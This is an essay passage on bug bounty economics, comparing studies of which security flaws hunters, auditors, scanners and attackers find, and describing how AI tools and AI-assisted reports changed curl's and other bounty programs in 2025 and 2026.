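| Insecure design flaws | 7 | 26 | 2 | 36 |
| Average flaws found per hour | 0.69 | 2.22 | 0.55 | 1.17 |

These are the figures in the paper's tables. Its text gives a higher total for free exploration in one place, 229 instead of 185.

The students were not paid bounties, but 64% of the flaws they found by free exploration were injection flaws, including about 100 XSS flaws that they found quickly. This suggests that XSS can dominate a list of flaws even without bounty rules, because it is common and easy to find. However, the students had only three hours each, and most had little security experience, so they were likely to find shallow flaws whatever the software contained.

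Checklist testing produced a very different mix of flaws. Only 14% of its findings were injection flaws, and it found more authentication flaws than free exploration did, despite finding a fifth as many flaws overall. Both groups tested the same system, so the difference can't be due to some flaws being rarer than others. Part of it may arise because someone following a checklist might test for XSS once and move on, while 63 students could report the same mistake in 100 different places. But the checklist also made testers look at parts of the system they might otherwise have ignored. So how many flaws of each kind are found depends on the testers' instructions as well as the software.

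The numbers for insecure design are harder to interpret. Code scanners found the most flaws in this category, 36, even though they only match patterns in code. That is further evidence that the category includes many flaws that aren't deep. Only eight of the 36 were more severe. Free exploration found 26 design flaws, of which eight were also more severe.

The study also shows how badly capture-recapture can go wrong in practice. The numbers in the table imply that the two manual methods shared between 23 and 26 flaws, which would put the total in OpenMRS at about 260 to 300, but the four methods together found more than 1,000. Free exploration and the code scanners shared only one flaw, so comparing them gives an estimate of 823 × 185 / 1 = 152,255. The first estimate was too low because the manual testers tended to find the same flaws, and the second was absurdly high because the scanners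 looked for such different ones.

Even the figure of 1,000 depends on how we count. About 220 of the flaws the scanners found were the same missing restriction in separate functions, and Elder and colleagues judged each to be low risk. Someone else might have counted them as one flaw.

### What do attackers exploit?

Attackers don't care what a bounty program pays for. If they often exploited kinds of flaw that hunters seldom report, that would suggest hunters were looking in the wrong places. Atefi and colleagues used a government catalogue of exploited flaws and comments in the projects' own records to identify 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had used. They compared these with the flaws that outside hunters had reported.

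The exploited flaws were more severe than those hunters reported. In Chromium, 71.4% were high severity, compared with 45.3% of hunters' reports. In Firefox, 62.5% were critical, compared with 25.8%. The exploited flaws were also more likely to affect stable releases, as expected, since most people use those. But the types of coding error were similar. Attackers most often exploited errors involving the limits of a block of memory, which were also the most common type in hunters' Firefox reports and the second most common in their Chromium reports. However, hunters rarely reported flaws in XPConnect, a part of Firefox that connects JavaScript to the browser's internal code, even though it had more exploited flaws than any other part.

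Atefi and colleagues suggest that programs should encourage hunters to shift towards the flaws attackers use, but they also warn that their results may not generalize because the sample has only 18 flaws. Two or three attacks on XPConnect could change the ranking. The sample also includes only attacks that someone noticed, and it leaves out flaws that hunters reported in time to prevent an attack. Even if the difference in severity is real, it doesn't show that hunters neglect deep flaws, since people rediscovered critical flaws more often than most others.

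A larger set of attacks involves smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. Companies often hire auditors to review this code before release. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 findings from public audits by 22 firms with 218 attacks that cost victims about $7.8 billion between January 2022 and March 2026. Its data cover audits, not bounties, so they can show only what auditors, one kind of paid outsider, miss.

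Logic errors were the most common class in the audits, at 14.6% of findings, but made up 2.4% of valid reports on HackerOne. Auditors' methods may explain part of the gap, and differences in the software may explain part of it too. HackerOne reports an unusually high rate of business logic errors at cryptocurrency and blockchain companies, whose systems have complex rules for moving money. Logic errors may therefore be a small share of reports elsewhere partly because ordinary websites have fewer of them relative to other flaws.

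Logic errors caused 37 of the 218 attacks, or 17%, which is close to their share of audit findings. Price manipulation looks more neglected. In these attacks, someone distorts a price that a contract relies on, for example to borrow more than their collateral is worth. It caused 43 attacks, or 20%, but made up only 4.3% of audit findings. Such a flaw can be deep because every line of the contract may work as intended, and an auditor has to think about the market outside it. Auditors may be catching up, as its share of findings grew from about 2% in 2022 to 6–7% by 2025.

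But the comparison has limits. Beyer warns that audit findings and attacks come from different sets of systems, since many of the attacked systems were never audited. Attackers also choose targets for money. Perez and Livshits, in a 2021 study that Beyer cites, found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2% of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable, and that most of the money at risk was in a few contracts. If price manipulation pays well, it will be common among attacks even if auditors find most of the flaws that allow it.

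The largest losses had little to do with flaws in code. Stolen private keys, which control access to funds, and phishing, which tricks people into approving a transfer, accounted for 44% of the money lost. A normal audit covers neither, and even a perfect reading of the code would not have found them. If we call these problems neglected, the cause is the scope that customers set for audits.

Almost half of the attacks, 105 of the 218, hit projects that had at least one public audit. We can't tell from this whether audits work without also knowing how many audited projects suffered no attack. *SoK* (2024), a survey of decentralized finance (financial services built from smart contracts), cites an estimate that an audit cuts the chance of an attack by a factor of four. That estimate may be too high, because projects that pay for an audit are probably more careful in other ways.

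Beyer, who works for an audit firm, attributes most of these failures to scope. He says that nine of the twelve largest attacks on audited projects had causes outside a conventional audit, but his list seems to support only eight. One of the other four, the 2022 attack on FEI/Rari, used reentrancy, in which an attacker calls a contract again before it has finished updating its records. Auditors routinely look for this well-known flaw. In the remaining three, he says, the faulty code came after the audit, was outside its agreed scope, or lay on a path that the auditors hadn't fully examined.

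Flaws that auditors miss aren't always deep, either. In September 2020 the lending service bZx lost over $8 million to what *SoK* (2021), an earlier survey of decentralized finance, calls a "trivial logic error". When users sent tokens to themselves, the contract added the amount to their balance without properly subtracting it, so they could double their money as often as they liked. Two independent audits had missed the flaw, though one test transfer could have revealed it.

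## Why do hunters look for shallow flaws?

The auditors who missed the bZx flaw presumably collected their fees anyway. A bounty hunter who misses a flaw earns nothing, so before starting a search it makes sense to ask how much it is likely to pay for each hour it takes:

expected pay per hour = p × a × (1 − d) × R / h

Here p is the chance of finding a flaw, a is the chance that triage accepts it, d is the chance that it is a duplicate, R is the reward and h is the number of hours the search takes, whether or not it succeeds.

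Suppose a hunter can spend four hours testing a shop's website for XSS, or 80 hours learning how its refund system works and looking for a flaw in the rules. With the invented numbers in the table below, the XSS search pays about $34 an hour and the refund search about $21. The last two columns show what each number would have to be, with the others unchanged, for the two searches to pay the same.

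| | XSS search | Refund search | Break-even value for XSS | Break-even value for refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of finding a flaw (p) | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Chance that triage accepts it (a) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.57 | none |
| Chance of a duplicate (d) | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.62 | none |
| Reward (R) | $500 | $15,000 | $317 | $23,700 |
| Hours (h) | 4 | 80 | 6.3 | 51 |

The refund flaw earns 30 times as much, but it takes 20 times as long to find and the search is less than a third as likely to succeed. The shop could make the refund search pay more per hour than the other one by raising the refund reward above $23,700, or by publishing documentation that cuts the search to under 51 hours. Better triage wouldn't be enough, because the search would pay only $28 an hour even if the shop accepted every refund report and nobody else found the same flaw.

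The order could also reverse without any action by the shop. If enough hunters look for XSS, the chance of a duplicate may rise above 62%, and the refund search then pays more. So the formula implies that hunters who can find deep flaws will switch to them once too many others are looking for shallow ones. Beginners may not have that option, because their chance of finding a refund flaw could be close to zero.

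### Irregular income and reusable work

The hourly average doesn't show how irregular the income is. In the 80 hours that one refund search takes, our hunter could make 20 XSS searches. The chance that none of the XSS searches pays is about 0.2%, while the refund search has an 89% chance of paying nothing. A hunter who works ten hours a week can make about six refund searches a year, with almost an even chance of earning nothing from any of them. Raising the refund reward to $23,700 would make the two averages equal but leave those odds unchanged, so a hunter who needs a steady income would want more than that.

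Hunters worry about uncertain pay. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) asked 56 hunters to list what affects their work. They had 159 hunters rate the resulting 54 factors, and interviewed 24 hunters. Nine interviewees brought up uncertainty about payment, and one described going days or weeks without finding a bug. Five said the uncertainty kept them from hunting full time, and four kept a full-time job elsewhere for financial stability. A full-time job makes it easier to risk 80 hours for nothing, but leaves only evenings and weekends for the search. More than half of the hunters in the rating survey spent ten hours a week or less on bounties.

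The formula also leaves out work that hunters can reuse from one search to the next. Suppose our hunter spends 40 hours writing a script that cuts each XSS search from four hours to one. Over 100 searches, the pay rises to about $96 an hour, including the time spent on the script.

What a hunter learns about the refund system is useful only at that shop, but it can pay off if the hunter keeps searching there. If 50 of the 80 hours went on learning the system, each later search would take 30 hours. Over three searches, the hunter would average about $37 an hour, slightly more than the XSS search pays without the script. This assumes that the second and third searches are as likely to succeed as the first.

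Some top hunters may use the first strategy. *On Bounties and Boffins*, a blog post from the security company Trail of Bits, reviews data from a study of 61 HackerOne programs over 23 months and Facebook's program over 45 months. The top 1% of HackerOne sellers, six people, averaged 1.17 flaws a month, and the top sellers reported to nearly five programs each. The post's author believes that some of them get very good at finding a few types of critical flaw, set up scanners and alerts, and start hunting when a new program opens. If so, the flaws they find are severe but shallow, at least for them.

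This is a guess, because the data record sales, not methods. Trail of Bits also sells the consulting that its post says companies should buy instead. But Ruohonen and Allodi also found a large gap in productivity between hunters on Open Bug Bounty, which they thought was probably due to differences in knowledge and the use of automated tools.

Even the best hunters probably had reason to care about their hourly pay. In the same data, the top six on HackerOne earned an average of $16,544 a year from these programs, and the top seven at Facebook earned $34,255.

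### Do hunters leave when the easy flaws run out?

If hunters take the easy flaws first, the chance of finding another should fall as a program ages, and hunters should move to newer programs. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues tested this in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), using the rewards paid by 35 public HackerOne programs up to February 2016.

They found that most programs had a burst of discoveries within weeks of launch, followed by a long decline. On average, the number of flaws rewarded each week fell roughly in proportion to 1/t^0.4, where t is the time since launch. A program that followed this curve would reward about 40% as many flaws in its tenth week as in its first, and about 16% as many in its hundredth. Not every program followed the pattern. Twitter's rate, for example, stayed almost constant.

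An earlier paper, *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (Zhao, Grossklags and Liu, 2015), found a similar pattern in data from HackerOne and Wooyun, a Chinese platform. Reports were declining at a considerable number of the organizations on HackerOne, and higher rewards were associated with more reports. That fits the formula, but a count of reports doesn't show whether the money attracted hunters to deeper flaws or only to more XSS.

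Maillart and colleagues then looked at individual hunters. They multiplied how often hunters reached their kth rewarded flaw in a program by the total reward they had earned by then:

expected payoff ∝ k^−1.85 × k^1.40 = k^−0.45

In these fitted curves, a tenth flaw was about one-seventieth as common as a first. A hunter who found ten flaws had earned about 25 times as much as for one, so later flaws paid better on average, but not enough to offset their rarity. The expected payoff at the tenth flaw was about a third of that at the first. When the researchers instead counted each hunter's flaws across all programs, the exponent became positive, at 0.19, and the expected payoff at the tenth flaw was about 50% higher than at the first. They conclude that hunters do better by spreading their work over many programs.

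This conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the data don't distinguish a hunter who leaves after one flaw from one who keeps searching without success. Hunters may leave because later flaws are hard to find, or later flaws may look rare because so many hunters leave. The researchers also had no record of the hours each search took, so their expected payoff doesn't measure pay per hour.

Their curve suggests that hunters who stay with a program keep finding flaws. If we treat it as the share of hunters who reach each number of flaws, only about 28% of those who found one flaw in a program went on to find a second, but about 82% of those who found nine went on to find a tenth. Perhaps the hunters who found nine were more skilled from the start, but we would also expect this pattern if learning a system made later searches shorter, as in the refund example.

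Maillart and colleagues suggest that each hunter has particular skills and habits of thought, and runs out of flaws that those skills can uncover. If that is the main reason hunters leave, paying them more to stay would achieve little, and a program would do better to recruit new people. In the study's data, a program with twice as many hunters had slightly more than twice as many rewarded flaws.

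The effect of new programs is easier to explain by incentives. In the simplest of the paper's statistical models, each program launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports that month at each existing program. A new program has easy flaws that nobody has reported yet, so a hunter is likely to find one and unlikely to submit a duplicate. The effect was smaller at older programs, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Hunters who chase new launches may have already left those programs.

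None of these studies classified flaws by depth. They show that hunters' activity falls as programs age, which would leave deep flaws behind if those take longest to find, but they don't show what the remaining hunters were looking for.

### How hunters choose between programs

Akgul and colleagues surveyed hunters, who rated 15 factors in choosing a program. Scope came first with a "worth" of 0.156, ahead of expected reward at 0.120. Familiarity with the technology was close behind reward, at 0.113. The chance that a hunter prefers one factor to another is the first factor's worth divided by the sum of the two, so a hunter would prefer scope to reward about 57% of the time.

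Hunters care about scope largely because it affects their chance of finding something. Fifteen of the 24 interviewees preferred a wide scope because more systems should contain more bugs. One looked for programs that pay nothing, because their flaws are easy to find. Three paid most attention to the rewards for low- and medium-severity flaws because they doubted they would find anything critical, while three who specialized in severe flaws cared most about the top rewards. These hunters seem to weigh the reward by their own chance of earning it, as the formula assumes.

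But a hunter who wants a wide scope or familiar technology isn't necessarily looking for shallow flaws. Two interviewees said a wide scope helped them understand how a product fits together. Three said familiarity helped them find more severe flaws, and only one said it helped with "the low hanging fruit."

Hunters rated slow or missing responses as the worst of 16 challenges, followed by unsatisfactory responses, such as a lower severity rating than they expected. Sixteen interviewees recalled disagreeing with a program's evaluation of a bug, and four blamed managers who didn't understand the technical details. These problems with triage could discourage searches for deep flaws in particular. A triager can watch an XSS attack run in a browser, but may need to learn the shop's refund rules before accepting that a sequence of ordinary clicks is a flaw. The study didn't compare types of flaw,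 so we don't know whether deep ones are rejected more often.

The acceptance rates in our example are higher than the 4–5% of reports that, according to Trail of Bits, qualified for payment in the public programs of Google, Facebook and GitHub. That figure includes reports from people who had found no flaw, whereas a in the formula applies only after a hunter has found one. If a were equally low for both searches, both would pay very little, but the XSS search would still pay more.

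Duplicates were among the five worst challenges in the ratings. Three interviewees said duplicates are mainly a problem for hunters who go after easy bugs, and two avoided bugs they considered popular with other hunters. So competition pushes some hunters away from shallow flaws, though perhaps not many, because duplicates may be less common than our example assumes. At YesWeHack's unusually low duplicate rate of 12%, the XSS search would pay about $50 an hour, though the duplicate rate for XSS alone could be much higher.

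Learning was the second most important benefit of bug hunting, just behind money. It can lead hunters to harder targets, as with one interviewee who learned a new technology, GraphQL, to find a bug. But the most common way to learn was to read other hunters' published reports, which 18 interviewees mentioned. Four pointed out that the same bug can often be found in other programs, and one said that "everyone will take the exploit or the attack vector from the report" and try it elsewhere. Reading reports spreads known patterns, which makes the flaws that fit them shallower.

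Reputation mattered much less, ranking ninth of the ten benefits. HackerOne awards points regardless of how long a search took, which favours many quick finds. This probably affects hunters' choices less than money does, though hunters may understate how much they care about status. Five interviewees said reputation helped them get invited to private programs, which can offer less competition.

### Does paying for reports discourage deeper work?

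*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) offers a more general economic explanation for why people neglect some of their work. It models a worker who divides their attention between several tasks, some of which the employer can measure better than others. In the main version of the model, the worker finds effort equally burdensome on every task, so they shift it towards the task where a little more effort adds the most pay.

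One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to students' test scores. An extra hour of test practice raises a teacher's pay, while an hour spent encouraging curiosity doesn't. A larger bonus for test scores gives teachers more reason to replace time spent encouraging curiosity with test practice. The school can't easily fix this by adding a bonus for curiosity, because it has no good way to measure curiosity. It may do better to pay a fixed salary. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for other tasks that compete for the same time.

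Risk matters in the model too. A worker values a pay scheme at

average pay − cost of effort − ½ × r × variance of pay

where r is how much the worker dislikes risk. In our example, the pay from one refund search has about 23 times the variance of the pay from 20 XSS searches. For a hunter who dislikes risk, the third term could therefore outweigh a higher average.

The argument applies to bug bounties where the company wants work that produces no report. The shop would benefit from knowing that a skilled person had spent 80 hours on its refund system and found nothing. But it can't easily check how carefully a hunter searched, or whether they searched at all, so a bounty pays nothing for a search that finds no flaws. Hunters therefore have little reason to examine a system thoroughly once they expect to find no more flaws.

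The argument fits less well when a hunter finds a deep flaw. A flaw that lets customers claim a refund twice may take weeks to find, but the shop can check a report of it in minutes by trying it. In our example, searching for the refund flaw pays less because of the odds of finding it, the hours it takes and the price offered, not because the shop can't measure the result. The shop can therefore offer more for such flaws, as Google has done. The school can't do the same for curiosity because it has no way to measure it.

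A fixed salary isn't a simple alternative either, because a bounty program that stopped paying for reports would probably lose most of its hunters, whereas a school that drops its bonuses still has teachers. Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the most easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, with stronger incentives for the first. This solution suits the shop better, since it could pay hunters for flaws they can demonstrate and pay salaried staff to review the design. The hunters' preference for shallow flaws would then matter less, as long as the staff actually did the reviews.

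### Hunters who choose hard targets

Some hunters spend a long time on one system. *Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017) covers the records of 2,504 hunters in 82 programs. About 60% had earned only one bounty. Among the more active hunters, a large group worked across many programs and a smaller group worked mainly on Chromium and Mozilla's software.

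They then surveyed nine active hunters from the two groups, and seven replied. The generalists spent at most half a day on finding and reporting a bug, while most of the specialists spent between one day and a week. The generalists were mainly interested in the bounties. The specialists also wanted to make the products secure and help users, and they tended to choose programs because they used the products and liked the organization behind them.

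This is good evidence that such people exist, but seven replies are too few to show how common they are. The paper is also inconsistent about whether three or four of the seven were specialists. Some of the days they reported were computer time. One specialist described a few hours of their own work and days or weeks of computing, and two said in a follow-up that they worked several hours a week while their computers ran constantly. If h counts only the hunter's hours, it may have been small for some of these searches.

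Large prizes could explain the specialists' choices just as well as interest. At the time, programs for browsers, operating systems and similar software offered between $500 and $100,000, while web and mobile programs offered between $25 and $15,000. Trail of Bits mentions one report to Chromium's program that earned $60,000. With a prize that size, our refund search would pay about $86 an hour, and a hunter interested only in money would choose it unless they needed regular income.

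Still, even a mild preference for interesting work can lead a hunter to accept lower pay. The deep search pays about $12 an hour less than the shallow one, so a hunter who would give up $13 an hour to study a refund system instead of testing forms would choose the deep search. Hunters surveyed by Akgul and colleagues ranked enjoyment third among the benefits of bug hunting, after money and learning, and eight interviewees said that other motives mattered more to them than money.

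Not every company can count on attracting hunters like these. The specialists in the study by Hata and colleagues worked mainly on two famous browsers that they used themselves. A company that makes payroll software needs someone to study its system for a week just as much, but there may be no outsiders who like the product enough to do it.

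## Do automated tools clear away shallow flaws or add to them?

AI tools now let almost any hunter leave a computer searching for flaws for days, as some browser specialists already did. These searches could clear away the shallow flaws and leave hunters only deep ones to find. They could instead fill triage queues with shallow and invalid reports, so that triagers take longer to reach reports of deep flaws.

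Automated tools may increase reports of shallow flaws before those flaws become scarce. Suppose a tool cuts the XSS search in our shop example from four hours to 15 minutes. Ignoring the cost of the tool, the search now pays $540 an hour instead of $34, so hunters have more reason to look for XSS. The refund search, at $21 an hour, pays better only when about 98% of XSS finds are duplicates, or when so few XSS flaws are left that a search has a 2% chance of finding one. A tool might also speed up the refund search, which would pay $171 an hour if it took ten hours instead of 80. The outcome therefore depends on which flaws the tools can find and how many of them there are.

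### What AI agents found in 2025

According to Williams, HackerOne's customers received more than 1,100 reports from autonomous agents, or "hackbots", in the period covered by its 2025 report, and 78% of the valid ones were XSS. HackerOne puts the valid share at 49%, which implies that agents sent about 420 valid XSS reports, roughly 3% of all the valid XSS reports that customers received in the year. HackerOne calls its hackbot data a five-month review, so the agents' share in those months may have been nearer 8%.

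Either way, hackbots reported too few XSS flaws to exhaust the supply. Companies that scan their own software are more likely to exhaust it, because they can remove flaws before any hunter sees them. Google's PageBreak agent has found over 500 XSS flaws in Google's own web applications, according to Keverenge (2026), *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*. That is more than all the hackbots in HackerOne's review reported to its customers.

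HackerOne also asked hunters which flaws AI tools were worst at finding, and 58% named business logic. Hunters compete with these tools, but their opinion fits the hackbots' record at the time. HackerOne expected the tools to get better at finding logic flaws as they matured.

### Can AI systems find deep flaws now?

The best-documented evidence from 2026 comes from curl, a free tool and code library that other programs use to transfer data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has perhaps 30 billion installations. He publishes what happens to the reports the project receives.

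In June 2026 curl fixed a flaw that had been in its code since March 2001. Stenberg (2026) called it the oldest curl vulnerability anyone had reported in his *Daniel's week* email of June 26. curl's library keeps connections open so that a program can reuse them. According to OSV's *CURL CVE 2026 8932*, the library should have opened a new connection when a program changed certain settings for the certificate that identifies it to a server. The library's check for changes omitted some of those settings, so it could reuse the old connection. This is a logic error and involves no misuse of memory that a tool could detect.

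Aisle, a company that sells AI security tools, found this flaw and five others with its AI platform, according to SecurityWeek (2026). Age alone doesn't make a flaw deep, as the five-year-old flaw at First American showed. But curl had paid hunters to search its code for almost seven years, and none had reported the flaw Aisle found. It affects only programs that use curl's library, not the curl command itself, so fewer hunters may have looked in the right place. curl rated it LOW, its lowest of four severity levels.

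A more serious flaw followed in September. An attacker's server pauses an upload from curl, sends part of a reply, and cancels the transfer but keeps the connection open. curl then releases the memory it used for the transfer but keeps a record of where that memory was. When the program using curl later shuts it down, curl downloads more data from the server into the same memory and can end up running the attacker's code. Stenberg writes in *Tag Archives*, a collection of his security posts, that Luna Tong of the AI developer Anthropic found the flaw with the company's OSS Scanner, which he presumes relies on its AI models. The curl project rated the flaw HIGH, the third to get that rating since 2021. It did not rate it CRITICAL because an attack would need so many conditions to hold at once that it would probably just crash the program.

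HackerOne's 2025 report listed multi-step attacks among the tasks that still needed a human, but this is no longer true for open-source code. Google, in *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era*, also claims that its AI tools find "deep, exploitable vulnerabilities" in systems as complex as Chrome, but it gives no count there.

These cases are weaker evidence about flaws in business logic, because anyone can give a tool curl's source code and documentation, but a shop may not publish its refund rules. The hunters in HackerOne's survey could still be right about those flaws.

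Most of what AI tools find in curl is much less impressive. Anthropic's Mythos model found one low-severity flaw in its first scan (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). An engineer from Trail of Bits then spent a week on the code, presumably using OpenAI's models, and produced 22 issues. By June 12, the curl project had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week* email).

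### How curl's bounty ended

curl started its bounty with HackerOne in April 2019. For years it confirmed more than 15% of the reports as vulnerabilities, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026). In 2025 the number of reports doubled and the confirmed share fell below 5%.

Reports also took longer to reject. Stenberg told Computer Weekly that bad reports used to be easy to recognize, but that he was now getting long, detailed ones that looked plausible and often turned out to be wrong. Some people who submitted reports pasted his questions into an AI tool and sent him its answers.

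Hackbots did much better than this in the same period, with almost half their reports valid, perhaps because they were looking for flaws that are easier to confirm. An agent that suspects XSS can load the page and see whether its script runs, while a suspected mistake in C code may need a carefully built test.

Even at curl, some AI-assisted reports were good. Stenberg (2025) wrote in his *Daniel's week* email of December 13 that people had used AI tools to find all three vulnerabilities then waiting for the next release. But early in 2026 the project received seven reports in 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the program would stop on January 31, to reduce what he called "terror reporting".

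curl moved its reports from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time. The number of reports fell, though Stenberg (2026), in his *Daniel's week* email of February 12, noted that worthless AI reports had already reached the new inbox. GitHub turned out to lack features the team needed, and curl went back to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, wasn't sure whether the fall came from ending the rewards or from the move.

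By late April the confirmed share was back at 15–16%, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, and almost all showed signs of AI use. The table below applies Stenberg's approximate ratios to an imaginary 100 reports in 2024.

| Period | Reports at a yearly rate | Share confirmed | Confirmed flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 | 15–16% | about 15 |
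| 2025 | 200 | under 5% | under 10 |
| Spring 2026 | about 400 | 15–16% | about 60 |

If the extra reports in 2025 had all been junk and nothing else had changed, the confirmed share would have fallen only to about 8%. It fell further because hunters also found fewer real flaws. Stenberg suggested that earlier hunters may already have found the easy flaws, which would explain the drop. But the number of confirmed flaws then rose at least sixfold, so either the remaining flaws had not been so hard to find or the tools had become much better at finding them.

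### Did ending the rewards improve the reports?

The improvement came after curl's bounty ended in January 2026, but the release of more capable AI models could also explain it. Several bounty platforms date the surge in AI-assisted reports to February 2026, when models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came out, according to Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*.

Better AI models explain the number of reports at curl more easily than the end of its rewards does. Ending the rewards should drive away people who send in weak reports for money. That would raise the confirmed share but lower the total, and at curl both went up.

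When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from 27 other projects confirmed the trend he described. He called the poll unscientific, and people who had noticed the trend were probably more likely to answer. Still, one of the projects was Firefox, which has long paid bug hunters, so reports can evidently improve even if a project keeps paying rewards.

Companies such as Aisle also have reasons to report flaws without payment. In its account of its curl findings, Aisle invites readers to see what its product could find in their own code. AISLE (2026) also claims that Stenberg's post about Mythos on May 11 set off a wave of research on curl. That wave could explain some of the later reports, but not an improvement Stenberg had already described in April.

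Google's experience suggests that money still matters. On October 1, 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its bounty program for open-source software, citing a large rise in automated submissions, the "vast majority" of them invalid. If better models were enough to eliminate bad reports, they should have done so even in a program that still offered rewards. However, Google may count as invalid some reports that curl would treat as ordinary bugs. Its program also covers many projects, and Google didn't publish the share of reports it confirmed, so we can't compare that share with curl's.

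Better tools probably account for most of curl's extra valid reports, and ending the rewards may have kept some bad reports away. A cleaner test would have been to end the rewards without changing platforms, in a year when AI models stayed the same.

### Reports keep arriving faster

The platforms' figures show that the surge continued through late 2026:

- HackerOne received 22% more reports in the third quarter than in the second.
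- Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, received 136% more in the first nine months of 2026 than a year earlier.
- HackenProof, a rival of Immunefi, averaged about 6,100 a month in the third quarter, 2.4 times its total for December 2025.

Ng gives all three figures. Submissions to Bugcrowd had already more than quadrupled within three weeks in March, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

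These figures include invalid and duplicate reports. Valid reports to HackerOne grew much more slowly, by 9% in the year to June 2026. That year included the first five months of the surge, so much of the extra volume was probably invalid or duplicate reports.

Invalid reports waste a program's time, but they don't raise the share of shallow flaws among those it finds. If an online shop receives 90 invalid reports, five valid reports of cross-site scripting (a shallow flaw) and five of deeper flaws in how it handles refunds, half of the flaws it learns about are shallow. Automated tools would raise that share only if they added valid reports of shallow flaws faster than valid reports of deep ones.

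Some of the growth consists of real but unimportant problems. Keverenge reports that Google complained in March about genuine coding mistakes in parts of a program that never run, or where such mistakes hardly affect security. At curl, about 43% of reports earlier in 2026 described what Stenberg calls "just a bug", a real mistake that isn't a vulnerability.

The share was even higher when Anthropic's scanner sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities on November 5. curl confirmed five, all rated LOW, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and the last got the problem backwards, so its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. curl had recently raised its standard for LOW, which reduced the number it confirmed. Even so, Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings remained so trivial.

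Real findings can also overwhelm a program. The Internet Bug Bounty, which HackerOne runs for open-source software, stopped taking reports because AI-assisted research had upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them, according to Briefly's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts*.

HackerOne disputes that curl is typical. Its co-founder Michiel Prins told Computer Weekly that open-source projects have small teams and few people to screen reports before they reach a developer, whereas most of HackerOne's customers pay for triage. HackerOne has an interest in saying this because it sells that triage, but the difference is real. HackenProof lets AI triage 70% of its submissions without a human. This should work well for spam and obvious duplicates, but it could be riskier for a report of a deep flaw unlike anything the system has processed before.

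### Are the shallow flaws running out?

For a few weeks in 2026, it looked as though curl's shallow flaws might have been cleared away. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July and expected an avalanche when they reopened. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *2026 August* that only seven reports arrived in the first week, and only one described a real vulnerability, which was rated LOW. A week later, in his *Daniel's week* email of August 14, Stenberg (2026) wrote that reports were still infrequent.

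The lull didn't last. curl published a record 18 vulnerabilities with its June release. With the next release, which followed the month without reports, it published nine for curl and its library. By early October, 22 vulnerabilities were waiting for a single release, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*. Later that month, he saw no end to the reports.

The supply of flaws lasts partly because people can combine curl's options in an almost unlimited number of ways. Stenberg writes that AI models now put together strange sequences of options that no real program is likely to use, and then report whatever goes wrong. This fits Spring's argument that software has no fixed stock of flaws to use up. Programmers also add new flaws as they change the code.

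A person working alone might need weeks to come across one of these sequences, which would make the flaws deep, but many people now have tools that can find them, which makes them shallow. Stenberg sees detailed duplicate reports that he thinks people couldn't have written unaided, and he believes someone else would have reported the scanner's 45 findings if Anthropic hadn't. Most of these newly found flaws are minor, so hunters can keep finding easy-to-find flaws while the average report matters less.

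### Do reports of deep flaws wait longer?

A team that can check five reports a day but receives six falls behind by one a day. If the team takes reports in order, a new report after 60 working days has 60 others ahead of it and waits 12 working days. The delay is the same whether the reports ahead of it are invalid, or valid but trivial.

The curl team confirmed the worst curl flaw of 2026 within hours of Tong reporting it on September 15. Her report included a complete setup for reproducing the attack, which Stenberg praised, so the team could quickly see how serious the flaw was. A less clear report of an equally deep flaw might have had to wait.

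The reports also take time from other work that prevents flaws. In May, Stenberg spent almost all his working days on them. During the July break, the maintainers went back to reviewing proposed changes, filling gaps in the documentation and working on neglected parts of the code. A large number of minor reports can therefore leave deep flaws in place even if every serious report gets a quick answer, because the people who know the system best have less time to study it.

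On October 26, curl began asking people to report LOW and MEDIUM flaws in public, where anyone can help assess them, and kept its private channel for HIGH and CRITICAL ones. Over 90% of recent submissions had quickly proved to be below HIGH, so the private queue should now be much shorter. But a deep flaw that looks minor will join the trivial ones in the long public queue. Stenberg considers the risk low, because researchers almost never understate the problems they report.

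## Do higher rewards for valuable flaws bring in more of them?

In our shop example, the refund search pays better than the XSS search once the refund reward passes $23,700. Google made a similar change in July 2024, raising the top reward for its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and leaving rewards for its least important ones almost unchanged. Wang and colleagues compared the bugs that hunters reported before and after. Google received many more bugs in its most important systems and more reports of exceptional quality, but a smaller proportional increase in severe bugs. We are less sure whether any of the extra bugs were deep.

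### What Google paid more for

In TechRadar's *Google reveals major increase in bug bounty rewards*, two Google engineers said that the company's systems had become more secure and bugs took much longer to find. Part of the raise may therefore have only made up for longer searches. Maillart and colleagues expressed the same idea in a simple 2016 formula, in which the reward rises steadily with time because each new bug is harder to find than the last.

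Rewards rose more for some flaws than for others. The table below shows the old and new rewards for an ordinary Google application, such as YouTube, from the reward tables that Wang and colleagues reproduce.

| Flaw on an ordinary Google application | Before July 2024 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Running commands on Google's servers | $31,337 | $75,000 |
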